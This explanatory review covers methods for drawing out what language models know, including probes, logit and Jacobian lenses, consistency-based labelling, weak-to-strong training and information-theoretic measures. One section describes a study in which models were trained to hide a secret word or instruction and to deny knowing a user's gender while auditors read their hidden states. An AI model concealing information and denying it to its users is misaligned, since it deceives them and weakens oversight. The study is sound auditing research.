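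In another experiment, they reduced the role of labelled examples by training a small network on true values for other statistics and using the model's own written answers as rough labels for the target statistic. The network never saw a true value for the target, yet it beat the written answers by 7.2 percentage points on average. When they left the written answers out of training, the network usually did worse than those answers. The hidden states and the written answers each seem to contribute something the other lacks.

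Researchers had already drawn useful predictions from a much simpler system that could not answer questions. *Unsupervised Word Embeddings Capture Latent Knowledge from Materials Science Literature* (Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues, 2019) computed word vectors from about 3.3 million scientific abstracts. A word vector is a list of numbers for a word, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The paper ranked materials by how close their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity.

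To test the method, they used only abstracts from before a given year and picked the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. Over the next five years, these materials were on average eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied as thermoelectrics. No abstract had stated the connection, so the prediction came from patterns across many of them. But a material that scientists study may turn out not to work well, so the vectors were probably predicting scientists' interests to some extent.

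### What a probe may have found instead

A probe can succeed by detecting something other than the property the researcher had in mind. This was clearest with methods that train a probe without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed giving a model both a statement and its negation, then searching the hidden states for a feature that takes opposite values for the two. Truth behaves this way, so they hoped the search would find it.

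Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, showed that many other features pass the same test and that the search tends to find the most prominent one. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each text at random, the probe tended to learn which word was there. When they added an invented character's opinion, it often learned that opinion instead of what was true.

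Labelled examples make this less likely but don't rule it out. Villuri and colleagues also trained a probe on hidden states from inputs without the premises, because their invalid conclusions were often less plausible than the valid ones. Validity can't be judged without the premises, but this probe still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the same kind of probe with the premises. Much of the original signal therefore came from plausibility. For invalid conclusions that only swapped two roles in the sentence, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the models had also partly computed whether the conclusions followed from the premises.

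The text of an answer can also indicate whether it is correct. In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves. Ten features of the text, such as its length and whether the sentence was complete, predicted correctness better than the 4B model's hidden states did, because the models' wrong conclusions were often sentence fragments.

*Inside-Out* may have a milder form of this problem. Its correct training answers matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which tends to produce messier text. The probe could have learned to score neatly written names higher. This could have raised the average K, though it wouldn't be enough to pick out the right spouse from 200 candidates, since many of the wrong names would be neatly written too. Researchers could check this by training a classifier on only the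 text of the same answers and measuring its K.

A probe may also detect recall rather than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is correct. Some wrong answers come from real associations. "Friends Again" is a wrong answer to the question about Paterson, but the band appears in the same article as he does, so a model that gives this answer may compute much the same hidden states as it would for the right one. BMW is a wrong answer with a similar association in the Volvo example, but the probe ranked it below both correct answers. *Inside-Out* makes the probe choose between answers to the same question, which is harder than sorting unrelated statements into true and false.

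A probe may outperform direct questions without revealing extra facts. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods and found that in many cases the probes did better only because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. In those cases, the probes didn't produce more answers that were both confident and correct.

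*LUMOS* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check what a model saw during training, so they can't tell whether the model stored a fact or inferred it.

### Reading secrets from a model's internals

A probe only tests for a property the researcher has already chosen. Other methods turn a hidden state into words, so an observer can find something unexpected. The simplest is the *logit lens*. A model normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer. If "Glasgow" is among the most probable words halfway through the network, the model may be using the idea of Glasgow even if its answer doesn't mention the city.

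Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether such methods could uncover secrets. They trained one model to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but wouldn't reveal it. The last gave advice that assumed the user was a woman (or, in a second version, a man) while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The researchers then told a smaller language model, the auditor, what kind of secret to look for and had it guess the secret.

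When the secret-keeping models answered ordinary questions, the auditor usually guessed their secrets better with words from their hidden states than with the conversation alone. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the models before the secret training. Those readings didn't help, except slightly with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful readings therefore came mostly from what the models had learned in the secret training. They could still be misleading. For example, one method sometimes produced words for both genders.

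Direct questions about the secret gave weaker results. Internal readings still helped with the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but the best text-only methods did better. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its hidden states may contain no trace of it. An observer who reads hidden states should therefore give the model a task that requires the secret. Asking for clothing advice is more likely to activate a belief about the user's gender than asking what that gender is.

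An earlier draft of the study overstated how well the internal methods worked, because the researchers had trained two of the models on little besides the secret, which biased their hidden states towards it all the time. For the final version, they mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated conversations. All of these secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning, and secrets that a model picks up over a long and varied training process may be even harder to find.

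### Which internal states a model can report

Hidden states may contain information that a model's answers don't, either because nobody has asked the right question or because the model can't put that information into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies this in Anthropic's Claude models. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the hidden state would affect the words the model produces now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. Applied to one hidden state, it lists words that the state tends to make the model produce in general, even if the model isn't about to produce any of them.

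In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At one point in the copied sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither number appeared in the output. *J-Space*, by an outside writer, reproduces a small example of the method on an open model.

The researchers then tested whether these word-like parts of the hidden state determine what the model reports. They asked the model to tell them about a concept, recorded the hidden state, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the remainder into a part made up of at most 16 of the lens's word directions and a part those directions couldn't account for. The first part contained a median of only 6–7% of the variation.

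Next, the researchers asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and tried to swap its choice for another by changing either the small or the large part of the hidden state. Changing the small part put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they changed the large part by the same amount. The 5% fell to zero when they also stopped the new item from re-entering the small part in later layers.

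A model may therefore be able to report only what is in this small part, while a probe can read the rest too. That would explain how a probe could find something that no question brings out. But the small part's 6–7% share of the variation doesn't mean that the model can report only 6–7% of what it has stored. The rest may contain the same information in another form, or details of grammar and formatting that no user would ask about. The lens also misses many concepts that take more than one token to write.

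What the model can report also depends on its task. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to predict the next word of a passage, it correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear among the lens's top words. When the researchers put a question about the next word's part of speech before the same passage, "adjective" appeared while the model was still reading. The model used the information in both cases, but the information was in a form it could report only when the question came first. A better question may therefore draw out at least some of what a probe finds, as Calderon and colleagues suggested.

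## How an observer can infer more than the model can state

An observer who sees only a model's text and output probabilities can ask thousands of questions and combine the replies, as in the Boardwalk example, but can't train a probe on the model's hidden states. How much the observer gains from combining replies depends largely on whether the model makes the same mistake in every one.

### Taking the majority

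The simplest way to combine replies is to ask many times and go with the majority. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent. The majority of 25 answers is right if at least 13 of them are, which has a probability of

P(majority correct) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), for k from 13 to 25

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. This comes to about 85%. The observer now does much better than the model without knowing anything about the subject.

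But the calculation assumes a 60% chance on every question. Suppose the chance is 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, where the training text perhaps repeats a popular misconception. A single answer is still right 60% of the time. The majority answer out of 25 is almost always right on the first half and right about 2% of the time on the second, which makes 51% overall. The observer would have done better to ask once, because taking a majority only cancels errors that differ from one answer to the next.

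Repeating the same prompt can't overcome this. With enough samples, the majority answer will be the one with a probability above one half, which an observer with access to the output probabilities can read directly. To correct the model's probabilities, the observer needs replies that draw on different information, such as when a band formed, where its members grew up and which clubs it played in.

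For numerical estimates, such as the population of a town, a standard formula gives the cost of shared errors. If n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of only 0.1, 25 estimates are worth about seven independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than ten.

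A language model's training already does some averaging of this kind. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that people give different answers to the same question, so a model that consistently gives their average answer will beat the average person. A model also tends to answer questions about a subject as the people who write about it would. This helps with questions about water, where those people are often hydrologists, but less with questions about astrology. If training has already removed much of the disagreement between writers, the remaining errors are probably more often ones that many writers share, which an observer can't remove by asking again.

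### Answers that constrain each other

Logic can expose some errors that repetition can't. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that band A is older than band B, 0.7 that B is older than C, and 0.4 that A is older than C. Its most probable answers are then that A is older than B, B is older than C, and C is older than A, which is impossible.

An observer can treat the three probabilities as independent evidence and multiply them for each of the eight possible combinations of answers. Two are cycles, with products of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.294 and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036. The observer rules these out and divides the other six products by their total, 0.67, so that they add up to 1.

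| Order, oldest first | Product | After excluding cycles |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.196 | 0.293 |
| A, C, B | 0.084 | 0.125 |
| B, A, C | 0.084 | 0.125 |
| C, A, B | 0.126 | 0.188 |
| B, C, A | 0.126 | 0.188 |
| C, B, A | 0.054 | 0.081 |

A is older than C in the top three rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.54. The observer therefore concludes that A is probably older than C, the opposite of the model's answer. The observer also lowers the two probabilities of 0.7 to 0.61.

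This reversal depends entirely on the assumption that the comparisons are independent. The model's probabilities are consistent even though its answers contradict each other. If the model gave the order A, B, C a probability of 0.4, and the orders C, A, B and B, C, A a probability of 0.3 each, its probabilities for the three comparisons would be exactly 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, and there would be nothing to correct. The observer should only reverse the answer if it has reason to think that the three comparisons rest on separate information. It can check this by applying the same correction to bands whose ages it already knows and seeing whether the corrected answers are right more often.

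Some models fail an even simpler check. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't should add up to 1. *Probability Contracts* (2026) reports that in one post-trained configuration the sum was too high for every pair of questions, with an error of 0.80. The model was therefore giving an event and its opposite an average probability of 0.9. The error fell to 0.44 when the researchers swapped the order of the yes and no options along with their labels. Much of the error therefore came from the answer format, so an observer who treated each "yes" as evidence about the world would be misled.

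### Maieutic prompting

In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) built an observer that uses logic on a larger scale. The version of GPT-3 they used labeled both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero" as true. Their method estimates whether a statement is true without relying on any single reply. It is named after Socrates' way of questioning people until their beliefs conflict.

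It starts by making the model argue both sides. For the statement that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, the prompt "False, because" might produce "Captain Kirk is a character in Star Trek", and "True, because" produces some argument for the other side. The method then asks the model about each explanation and about its negation. If the model accepts one and rejects the other, the explanation stays. If it accepts both or rejects both, the method asks for explanations of the explanation, and drops any branch that is still inconsistent after the second round. This produces a tree of up to 18 explanations. Each one at the end of a branch gets a weight:

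w = [P(true | E) − P(true | not E)] / [P(true | E) + P(true | not E)]

where E is the explanation. If the model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for both E and its negation, the weight is zero, so a general tendency to agree doesn't count as evidence. Finally, a standard solver looks for the assignment of true and false to all the statements that satisfies as much of the total weight as possible, including the links between statements that support or contradict each other.

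| Method | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt with examples | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| Majority over sampled explanations | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 |

*Percentage of statements judged correctly on the development sets of three true-or-false tests. Guessing would score about 50.*

Taking a majority vote gained 3 to 10 points over the standard prompt, while the logical method gained 14 to 25 with the same model. Jung and colleagues chose their settings on the development sets, which could have inflated the results, but scores on separate test sets were about as high.

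GPT-3 wasn't the only source of information, though. In the main experiments, a smaller model called RoBERTa, also trained on a large amount of text, classified which explanations supported or contradicted each other. RoBERTa probably contributed few of the answers on Com2Sense, because a version fine-tuned on that benchmark scored only 59.4% on the test set, compared with 75.0% for maieutic prompting. On CREAK the figures were 80.3% and 85.3%, so its contribution there could have been larger.

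### Labels that predict each other

Maieutic prompting checks the replies about one statement at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistency across thousands of statements at once. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed solutions to school mathematics problems, and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best according to a base model. It scores a set of labels like this:

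U = α × Σ log P(label i | claim i, all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label when the other claims and their labels are in its prompt. If the labels follow a concept the model has learned, such as whether a solution is correct, each one is easy to predict from the rest. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score has a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem "true". The constant α sets the balance between the sum and the penalty.

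The search begins with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if the score goes up. If the score goes down, it usually undoes the change, but sometimes keeps it, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck. Wen and colleagues then used the finished labels as examples in a prompt or fine-tuned the model on them.

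Llama 3.1 8B judged 77.0% of the mathematics solutions correctly after fine-tuning on its own labels, and 78.1% after fine-tuning on the right answers. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 90.9% with its own labels and 92.0% with the right answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On Alpaca, which asks which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, it scored 68.0% with its own labels and 65.5% with labels from human annotators.

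One test used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was by the man. Five human annotators got about 60% right, while the model got about 80% with ICM's labels, the same as with correct labels. An observer who knew only that the two posts in a pair can't both be by the man had apparently drawn out an ability that the annotators lacked and couldn't have taught.

In a follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that the base model got about 75% of the blog pairs right with no examples, not the 65% that Wen and colleagues had measured. They suspect that the lower score was partly due to the original prompt ending in a space, which is rare before a word in the training text and common before a number. If they are right, the model already did much better than the annotators when simply asked, and the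 method added only a few points.

They also put examples with random labels in the prompt. This alone closed 53–93% of the gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labeled ones, depending on the dataset. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so most of that improvement came from showing the model what the task was. A simple procedure that fed the model's predictions back in as examples, and removed contradictions between rounds, closed 83–100% of the gap.

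Another problem with the TruthfulQA result is that the dataset's consistency rule used the correct labels. It required answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government. If a model confidently labels London as wrong, the rule makes it label Rome and Moscow as wrong too.

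When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code, the accuracy of ICM's labels on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell sharply to about 46% before the search had finished. On the blog pairs, it peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to 60%. Wen and colleagues confirmed that they had used the same settings. Someone with known answers could stop the search when accuracy peaks, but an observer who needs this method doesn't have those answers.

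### Consistent and wrong

Even a search that works as intended only finds a set of labels that fit together, and false labels can fit together too. Wen and colleagues built a test where the "better" poem in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. It would be more worrying if the method settled on the wrong concept with high confidence.

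Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found this with related methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They asked whether political statements rated by a fact-checking website were factually correct. Nearly every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When they added a character who agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, picked at random, most methods' performance fell by more than 10 percentage points. Many of these methods were probes. They didn't test ICM, but they did test a similar method that takes less compute and relies on prompting alone, feeding a model's predictions back in as examples.

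The methods also produced about as much confidence on political value judgements as on mathematics. An observer who relies on consistency may therefore get a firm answer to a question that has no factual answer.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains theoretically both the successes and the failures. It treats ICM and similar methods as searches for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole, and shows that such a search succeeds when the model's probabilities already closely approximate how the data arose. Searching for consistency can then correct an isolated error that conflicts with the model's other predictions. But if the model has learned a widespread misconception along with the usual arguments for it, the misconception is the answer that fits its other predictions.

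This is also why greater consistency isn't enough to show that a method works. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports that models were more likely to accept exactly one of two opposite answers to a survey question when given ICM's labels as examples than when given the correct labels. That makes their answers more consistent, but not necessarily closer to what people in the survey said.

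### Comparing the probabilities of two findings

An observer can also get information about a question without asking it. In a hypothetical example from Cunningham, the training text contains many astronomical records with a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on 16 June, a good predictor would answer as an astronomer would, without accounting for the cycle. But if given the prompt "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it might continue correctly, because the cycle helps to predict records. An observer could then compare the continuations for different dates and find the cycle. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outdoing people in this way.

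A test called BrainBench came closer in 2024. It takes abstracts from recent issues of the *Journal of Neuroscience* and pairs each with a version that reports a different result. The model doesn't have to answer anything. As *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes, the researchers compute the perplexity of both versions, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text:

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/N)

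where N is the number of tokens. They count the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, and the size of the difference as its confidence. In an illustration of the method, one version has a perplexity of 1.459 and the other 2.173, which correspond to average token probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.46 (as geometric means), so the model chooses the first.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) reports that models chose the real result more often than neuroscientists did, and that a model with extra training on the neuroscience literature did better still. The models were also right more often when they were more confident, so an observer can act on the confident predictions and ignore the close ones.

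A model could also pass such a test without predicting the results. It may have seen the abstract, or an earlier version of the paper, during training. Or the altered version may read slightly less naturally because someone edited it. A good control for the second possibility would be to give the model only the sentences with the results, without the background and methods. If it still preferred the real ones, it wouldn't be predicting the outcome of an experiment, since it wouldn't know what the experiment was.

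*Beyond Human-Like Processing* adds that models trained on text in reverse order also did very well on BrainBench. They can't have been reasoning from the background to the methods to the results, as a neuroscientist would. This result fits the original study's explanation that the models pick up patterns spread across thousands of papers, much as the word vectors did with thermoelectric materials, but it fits equally well with the models using shallower patterns.

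An observer has learned more than the model could state only if the same model does worse when someone describes the experiment and asks what it found, so outperforming neuroscientists isn't enough to show this. The grammar studies suggest that small models are likely to do worse when asked directly, and that large ones are less likely to.

### A student that outperforms its teacher

So far the observer has been a fixed procedure. Shlomi's alien is supposed to be smart, and the closest equivalent in these experiments is a stronger language model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on the answers of weak ones. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used the weak model to represent the people. The experiment also tests whether a model can become more accurate than the one whose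 answers it was trained on.

They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could possibly do. The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

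If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those predictions disagreed with the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing, and students predicting which chatbot replies people prefer usually recovered about 10%.

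Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less often with their teacher's errors, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The errors are harder to learn because they follow the quirks of a small model, while the correct labels follow a concept the student has already learned from its own training text. With longer training, the student began to learn the errors too, sometimes before it had gone through the data once. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the student should stop training before it fits the teacher's labels too closely.

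Later work supports the basic result, but its explanation of that result doesn't help the claim about the alien. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used open models, with teachers of 1–3 billion parameters and students of 7–9 billion, in a setup that matches an earlier open-weight reproduction. It explains that a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and end up at 75% because the two have different knowledge. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a similar explanation with a mathematical model, in which the student has difficult general skills from its pretraining and the teacher adds the specialised ones.

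The most direct evidence comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They repeated the experiment with hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early snapshots failed to outperform their teachers, but the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. They also prove, in a simplified mathematical setting, that a student with random initial weights does worse than its teacher on a hard enough concept, even if it trains on correct labels.

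So GPT-4's answers came partly from its training text, which included much of what people have written on the same subjects, and GPT-2's labels mainly indicated which question to answer. Burns and colleagues raise a version of this problem, noting that science questions much like the ones in their tests were very likely in GPT-4's training text. For the largest models, a prompt with five correct examples often did as well as fine-tuning, which also suggests that the models already had the knowledge and that it was easy to draw out. An alien that starts out ignorant of Earth has no such knowledge.

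Even a learner that starts with no relevant knowledge can sometimes beat its teacher, however. Suppose a teacher labels whole numbers from 1 to 100 as "large" if they are above 50, but has a 30% chance of getting each label wrong. A learner that has never seen a labelled number can collect a few thousand labels, notice that the proportion of "large" jumps after 50, and then label every number correctly. It averages out the teacher's errors as the majority vote does, but across similar questions instead of repeats of the same one. Yao and colleagues acknowledge other theoretical work in which students without pretraining outperform their teachers, under particular assumptions about the model and its training.

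If the teacher instead always labels the numbers from 51 to 60 as "small", the student will conclude that the cut-off is 60. It could discover the mistake only from the teacher's other answers or from another source. A clean experiment would train the student only on the teacher's output and then test it on questions the teacher gets wrong. The student would then have no prior knowledge to estimate and subtract from the result.

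### Constitutional AI

Shlomi's example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI. He thinks it shows, in a sense, that a smart alien with access to a helpful language model could figure out how to write text that follows a set of human rules. The method starts with a model that people have trained to be helpful, and aims to make it harmless using a short list of written principles instead of human judgements about harm.

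In the first stage, the model gets a request that invites a harmful reply, and writes one. The developers then prompt it to criticise the reply using one of the principles, and prompt it again to rewrite the reply to remove the problem. After several rounds, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the final versions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each request. A language model reads both replies and a principle, and the probabilities it assigns to the two options become a label for which reply is better. The developers train a separate preference model to predict these labels, then use reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

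The method draws out knowledge that a plain request doesn't. A model that writes a harmful reply can often identify what is wrong with it, just as a model may recognise Love and Money in a list without being able to name the band. A few pages of principles can't contain much information about how to handle thousands of different requests, so by the argument from small training, most of what the final model learned about harm must have come from the language models themselves.

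But here language models write the replies, criticise them and choose between them, and the developers' software only passes text from one step to the next, so no outside reasoner draws any conclusions. This is self-training, in which one ability of a model (judging replies) improves another (writing them). It also involves human judgement, because, as Burns and colleagues note, the process begins with a model trained on human feedback. And it changes how a model behaves, whereas Shlomi's main claim was that the alien could correctly answer questions that the model couldn't.

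Wen and colleagues later used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, telling it only that one reply was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. An assistant trained on those labels scored about as well on average as one trained on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and code. Another Anthropic model, not people, assigned the scores. This is stronger evidence than Constitutional AI that a pretrained model's judgements can replace human ones, but the labels still come from a model and are used to train a copy of it.

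The preference model is the part of Constitutional AI that most resembles Shlomi's alien. It is trained on many noisy judgements from another model, learns what they have in common, and applies this to new replies. It could well be more reliable than the individual judgements, for the same reason that a majority is more reliable than a single vote. But like GPT-4 in the experiments with weak teachers, it started out as a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing.

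## Separating the model's information from the observer's own

If an observer asks a model a few hundred questions about British bands and then correctly names Love and Money as Bobby Paterson's band, the observer may have learned this from the replies. It may also have known the band already, or worked out the answer from the question itself. The same doubt applies to the strong models that outperformed their weak teachers. Finding out what the model contributed requires measuring how much worse the observer would have done without the model's replies.

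### What processing can't add

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. An observer who thinks 40 bands are equally likely to have played at the Boardwalk has log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, of uncertainty. This is the entropy of the answer, H(Y). The *mutual information* between the model's replies X and the answer Y is the average amount by which the replies reduce that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

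If the replies always narrow the list to eight bands, three bits of uncertainty remain, so the replies supply about 2.3 bits. A historian who has already narrowed the list to two bands starts with only one bit of uncertainty, so the same replies can give her at most one bit.

The *data processing inequality* limits what anyone can do with the replies afterwards. For any procedure t that an observer runs on them, including one that makes random choices,

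I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Taking a majority of the replies or looking for contradictions among them can therefore reveal information they already contained, but can't add to it. If an observer's conclusions contain more information about bands than the replies did, the extra information must have come from what the observer already knew.

An alien that gets more sums right than GPT-3 looks like an exception. Mutual information doesn't measure this gain because it is defined for an observer who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know, including the answer to any sum. A real observer's success can come from the model or from the observer's own knowledge or computation.

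The model's contribution can't always be separated from the observer's. Suppose the model's replies reveal that Liam Gallagher sang at the gig, and the observer knows that Gallagher was the singer of Oasis. Together these facts give the answer, but neither helps alone, so there is no natural way to divide the credit. It makes more sense to ask how much the replies add to what a particular observer already knew.

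### Encrypted text and readable text

Mutual information also gives the wrong result for text that nobody can read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a method in which the encryption key is public. Anyone with unlimited computing power could work out the decryption key from it and recover the message. The encrypted and readable versions therefore have the same mutual information with whatever the message is about, although a person who gets the encrypted one learns nothing.

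The problem is worse for hidden states. A model computes them from the question using fixed weights, so by the data processing inequality they can't have more mutual information with the answer than the question has. The question about Paterson has one right answer, so an observer who knows the answer to every question doesn't need the model. The calculation with 40 bands avoided this problem only because it specified what the observer didn't know.

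Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Conditional probing* that probing was never meant to estimate mutual information. They disagree with researchers who concluded from this inequality that probing a model's hidden states is not meaningful. A network does useful work when it turns a sentence into a form that a simple classifier can use, much as decryption makes a message readable, and a good measure should count that work.

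### Usable information

Xu and colleagues' solution is to limit the observer to some class of predictors, V, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f reads X and assigns a probability to every possible Y. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer, and the uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the class can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y), over all f in V

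*Usable information* is the drop in this loss when the observer gets to see X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

The definition requires that the observer can always ignore X, so on average X can't make the best predictor worse. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function. If V contains only ordinary text classifiers, usable information is close to zero for the encrypted message and rises when someone decrypts it.

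Xu and colleagues say that this violates the data processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says that it doesn't, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use. They don't really disagree, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and usable information doesn't follow it.

A single question shows how the numbers work. Suppose there are two possible answers and the observer initially gives the right one a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of one bit. After reading the model's replies, it raises this to 0.8, which is a loss of 0.32 bits. The gain is

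log₂(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the gain on a single question can also be negative. If the replies make the observer equally confident in the wrong answer, the probability of the right one falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a loss of 1.32 bits. An observer who is 80% confident after the replies on 100 such questions, and right on 80 of them, gains an average of 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits. Counting only the questions where the model helped would give an average of 0.68 bits, more than twice the actual gain.

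A more capable observer can get less usable information from a model than a less capable one. Its loss is lower after reading the replies, but it was also lower before, and the gap between the two observers may have been larger then. A historian, for example, can end up with better answers than a newcomer while gaining fewer bits from the replies.

### Subtracting what the observer already had

Hewitt and colleagues show why we can't always allow for an observer's prior knowledge by scoring it separately and subtracting that score from the score for the model's replies. In an invented example, a historian of 1980s music can answer 70 questions out of 100, and a newcomer who relies entirely on the model's replies can answer 50, mostly about the 1990s. Subtracting gives −20, which makes the model look useless to the historian. But if she can answer 90 with the replies in front of her, they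 have added 20.

Their *conditional* usable information makes the second comparison. If B is what the observer already has and R is the new source, then

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

The conditional method trains one predictor on B alone and another on B and R together. Hewitt and colleagues tried it on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to measure how much its last layer reveals about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. Subtraction gave 0.16 bits and the conditional method gave 0.20. In RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers, but the conditional method showed that only the information predictable from the word itself fades.

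Both versions depend on finding the best predictor in the class, which nobody can do exactly for large networks, so researchers train a predictor and use its loss on new examples. The result understates what the model contributed if the predictor that includes the replies is poorly trained, and overstates it if the predictor without them is. Researchers also have to choose the class on other grounds. A linear probe and a large language model will give different figures for the same hidden states, and both figures can be correct.

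### Observers with limited computing time

Usable information measures how much a source helps with one chosen question. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask instead how much an observer with limited computing time can learn from some data, whatever the question. They look for the program P that runs within a time limit T and gives the shortest total description of the data X:

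|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of the best program is called the *epiplexity* of the data, and it measures the structure that the observer can find. The other term, the time-bounded entropy, measures everything that still looks random to the observer.

They illustrate this with cellular automata, rows of on-off cells that update according to a simple rule about each cell and its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models quickly mastered rule 15, which has a simple repeating pattern, but made no progress on rule 30. The models kept improving on rule 54 as they used more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The first row determines the last under all three rules, so an observer with unlimited time would learn nothing from seeing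 the last row.

For an observer with limited time, then, computation can be a source of knowledge. Finzi and colleagues' main example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. An observer that plays well after talking to a language model about chess might likewise have worked out its best ideas from the rules, but it couldn't have worked out who formed the band Love and Money. Obscure facts are therefore better than mathematics or chess for testing whether an observer learned something from a model.

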